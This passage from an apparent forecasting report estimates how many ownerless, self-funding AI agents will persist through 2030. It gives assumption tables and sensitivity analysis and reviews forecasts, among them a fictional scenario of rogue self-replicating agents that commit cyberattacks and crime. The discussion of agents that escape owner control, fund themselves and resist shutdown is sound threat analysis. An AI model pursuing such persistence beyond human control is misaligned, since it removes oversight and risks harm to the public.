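| Serious agents launched in 2026 | 5,600 | 15,000 | 42,000 | Low and high measured, then scaled up to a year; central judged |
| Launches in 2025 compared with 2026 | 10% | 10% | 10% | Judged |
| Yearly growth in launches after 2026 | None | 2-fold | 2.4-fold | Judged |
| Share of launched agents that are released | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Judged |
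| Share of released agents with an endowment | 1% | 5% | 10% | Judged |
| Share that earn their costs, if released by the end of 2026 | 0% | 1% | 5% | Judged |
| Share that earn their costs, if released later | 0% | 5% | 20% | Judged |
| Yearly survival of other causes, to the end of 2027 | 30% | 50% | 80% | Judged |
| Yearly survival of other causes, from 2028 | 30% | 70% | 90% | Judged |

The measured launch figures come from *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which covers the first 104 days of the ERC-8004 registry. About 1,600 registrations showed signs of upkeep and about 12,000 declared a service, which scale up to 5,600 and 42,000 a year. These annual figures are rough because registrations come in bursts. Ethereum had over 13,000 in its launch-day surge and few afterwards, while BNB Smart Chain peaked at over 6,000 a day and then settled at around 1,000 a day. The figures also miss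 agents that never register. The estimate excludes the jump to 2.36 million registrations in the autumn because the number with a readable description hardly changed. Launches in 2025 were probably much lower, since x402 appeared only in May of that year and Automaton not until 2026.

*Releases.* There are no data on how many agents become ownerless. The central figure is 1%, or 150 agents in 2026. It is low because most people who launch an agent probably want to control it or keep its profits.

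An endowed agent here is one with enough money to last until at least the end of 2030. Running the hourly agent for five years costs about $3,500, far less than the sum it would need to run on interest forever. The central figures imply seven or eight endowed agents in 2026.

*Earnings.* The x402 records and the trials with real money suggest that very few agents earn the $701 a year that the hourly agent needs. The central estimate of the share that do rises from 1% to 5% for later agents because models are improving quickly, although competition could cancel much of the benefit.

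Other causes of death include retired models, closed hosts, broken code and theft. The central survival rate rises from 50% to 70% a year on the assumption that agents learn to switch models without help. For simplicity, the same rate applies to endowed agents and to those that live on their earnings, although agents that live on their earnings can also lose their customers.

### This report's estimate

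Under the central assumptions, people released 150 agents in 2026, and 6% of them, or nine, can cover their costs. On average, half of those nine (4.5) survive 2027. Agents released in 2025 add about 0.2, for a total of about five.

| Persistent agents | Low | Central | High | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2026 | 0 | 0.5 | 25 | 0 to 4 |
| End of 2027 | 0 | 5 | 270 | 0 to 40 |
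| End of 2030 | 0 | 125 | 12,000 | 5 to 1,200 |

The central estimate for December 2026 is an average of about 0.45 persistent agents. If agents survive independently of one another, there is a 64% chance that none will exist then.

The low column uses every low assumption and the high column uses every high one, so both outcomes are unlikely. The likely range is a rough 80% range. It assumes that the inputs vary independently and that each has a one-in-ten chance of being below its low value and the same chance of being above its high value. But better models could raise both earnings and survival, and many agents may depend on the same supplier, so the true range is probably wider.

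Most of the 125 agents in the central estimate for 2030 would be young. The estimate includes 84 agents released in 2029 and fewer than two released in 2026.

The revenue ceiling doesn't rule out any of these figures. About 62 of the 125 agents would live on their earnings, and at $1.92 a day each they would need $119 a day, or 0.6% of the x402 revenue that Jin and colleagues measured. In the high estimate, roughly 8,000 earning agents would need $15,300 a day, or 72% of that revenue. If ownerless agents received only 1% of x402 revenue, the total would have to reach $1.5 million a day to support that many, a little over half its peak in late 2025.

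Most ownerless agents would not be persistent. The next table gives central estimates for the persistent ones. These estimates are based on the judgements that agents unable to cover their costs last 25 days on average, and that a quarter of those that stop leave behind usable code and keys.

| Ownerless agents | December 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.5 | 5 | 125 |
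| Running, but released less than a year ago | 20 | 50 | 390 |
| Dormant | 35 | 100 | 1,000 |

A count of every ownerless agent running at the end of 2030 would therefore be about four times the persistent count, or about 12 times if it included dormant agents. An agent that sleeps between scheduled runs, as Costanza does, counts as running.

### Which assumptions matter most

In this table, one assumption changes at a time and the others stay at their central values. If an assumption has separate values for earlier and later years, both change together.

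| Assumption changed | Persistent agents at the end of 2030: low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Share released | 13 | 627 |
| Growth in launches | 25 | 201 |
| Launches in 2026 | 47 | 351 |
| Share that earn their costs | 63 | 312 |
| Yearly survival | 42 | 184 |
| Share with an endowment | 75 | 189 |

The share of agents that are released matters most and has the least evidence. It depends on people's choices, so better data on model prices or agents' abilities would not be enough to determine it.

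The table probably understates the importance of endowments, because one rich sponsor could sharply raise the number of persistent agents. At $3,500 each, $1 million would endow about 285 hourly agents. If a sponsor released them at the end of 2029 and 70% survived the next year, they would add about 200 persistent agents by the end of 2030, more than the central estimate. The large DAOs described earlier could easily afford this, though none is known to be planning it.

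If inference were free, the same endowment would support only about 17% more hourly agents. Cheaper hosting would increase the number more.

### Published forecasts

There seem to be no published forecasts of how many agents will meet this definition. The closest numerical forecast is *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off *AI 2027*. In the scenario, a developer releases a capable open-weight model in mid-2026, and people use it to launch agents that copy themselves and that nobody can control. About 100,000 are running by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027.

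Those figures are not directly comparable with the estimate here. In the scenario, 70% of the agents try to earn money, and most of these send some of it to the people or companies that launched them. Another 20% carry out cyberattacks and start with government resources. Many of the agents would therefore have an owner or sponsor in the sense used here. Also, none could be persistent by November 2026, because the first wave started only that summer.

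November 2026 has passed without any public sign of a wave that large. Running 100,000 hourly agents would cost $192,000 a day, nine times the x402 revenue on Base in the month that Jin and colleagues studied, so legitimate x402 sales could not have supported them. The agents could still exist, because many of them in the scenario fund themselves through crime, which would not show up as x402 sales.

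*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, gives no number but argues that such agents will probably appear soon. It notes that a small set of text files distinguishes one agent from another, and that these files are much easier to copy than a model. It also argues that agents can afford to work for much less than people. It concedes that many attempts at self-funding fail and that real successes are hard to tell from hype. The argument about copying is strong, but the number of agents that persist depends on how long each copy can pay its bills, not on how easily it is made. The argument about low wages is weaker because agents also compete with other agents whose costs are equally low.

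Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents "a near-term possibility", also without giving a number or a date. They accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet partly because earning enough is difficult, but they expect this to delay such agents rather than prevent them. They argue that an agent could survive by making money in one narrow field or only some of the time. They also say that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common such agents are but could not rule them out.

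The central estimate of a handful of persistent agents by the end of 2027 is compatible with this view, because such agents would exist but be extremely rare. It also fits the point about narrow fields, because only a few per cent of released agents would have to find a niche.

Qu and colleagues add that even a few such agents could matter, and compare them to early malware, botnets and blockchains. The comparison works best for agents that can copy themselves and resist being shut down, but a persistent agent need not do either. For example, an agent that sells price data from a single rented server would count towards the total but have little effect on anyone except its customers.

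Industry forecasts are far higher. *Agent Adoption* (2025), by the market research company IDC, projected more than a billion active agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. A later Chinese-language IDC forecast, reported in TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*, put the number at 28.6 million in 2025, 79.4 million in 2026, and 2.216 billion in 2030.

These forecasts count agents that have operators. IDC's four categories are agents built into business software, standalone products, agents that employees assemble without writing code, and custom-built systems. All four work for companies, and someone in each company can change them or switch them off. TMTPost reports that the underlying measure, "daily active agents", counts the agents that enter business processes and complete tasks each day. An agent can count as active without having a wallet or earning anything.

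IDC also expects the billion agents of 2029 to cost a little over $68 billion a year in model use. That averages about 19 cents a day each, less than any of the agents budgeted earlier. They can be this cheap partly because many run inside software that a company already pays for.

The industry forecasts are still useful as a guide to growth. IDC's later figures imply that the number of agents will grow 2.4-fold a year, and the estimate here uses that rate as its high assumption for launches. More operated agents could mean more abandoned ones, but most abandoned agents would stop when their company cancelled the account. The central estimate is one persistent agent in 2030 for every 18 million agents in IDC's forecast.

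### What would change the estimate

The most useful evidence would be a survival rate for agents that no longer receive support. Conway Research and build or die, whose platforms stop agents that can't pay, may already have the data for this. The central assumptions imply that about 8% of newly released agents would still be running after 90 days, with 5% able to cover their costs and 3% unable to but with money left. A measured rate of 20% would suggest that the estimate is too low, especially if few of the survivors had large reserves, while 1% would suggest that it is several times too high.

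A search for candidates in early 2027 could narrow the estimate for the end of that year more than any forecast would, because the agents that could count by year-end will already have been released. If most promising candidates turned out to have operators, the estimated share released would have to fall.

Other evidence would raise the estimate:

- A sponsor or DAO endows hundreds of agents and gives up control of them.
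- Dozens of independent sellers on x402 earn more than $58 a month from unconnected buyers for a whole year.
- An agent gets through the retirement of its model and the closure of its host without human help.
- Hosts start selling several years of prepaid service to customers without accounts.

And some would lower it:

- Large hosts or model providers start requiring proof of identity from customers who pay in crypto.
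- x402 revenue keeps falling after wash trades are removed.
- Courts hold the people who launch ownerless agents liable for whatever the agents do later.
- A company that many agents depend on closes, and few of them manage to move.

Costanza will be an early test, though it can't count as persistent before May 2027. If it receives its last donation before the end of 2026 and is still running a year later, it could be the first confirmed case. One case would be consistent with the central estimate and would rule out an estimate of zero.
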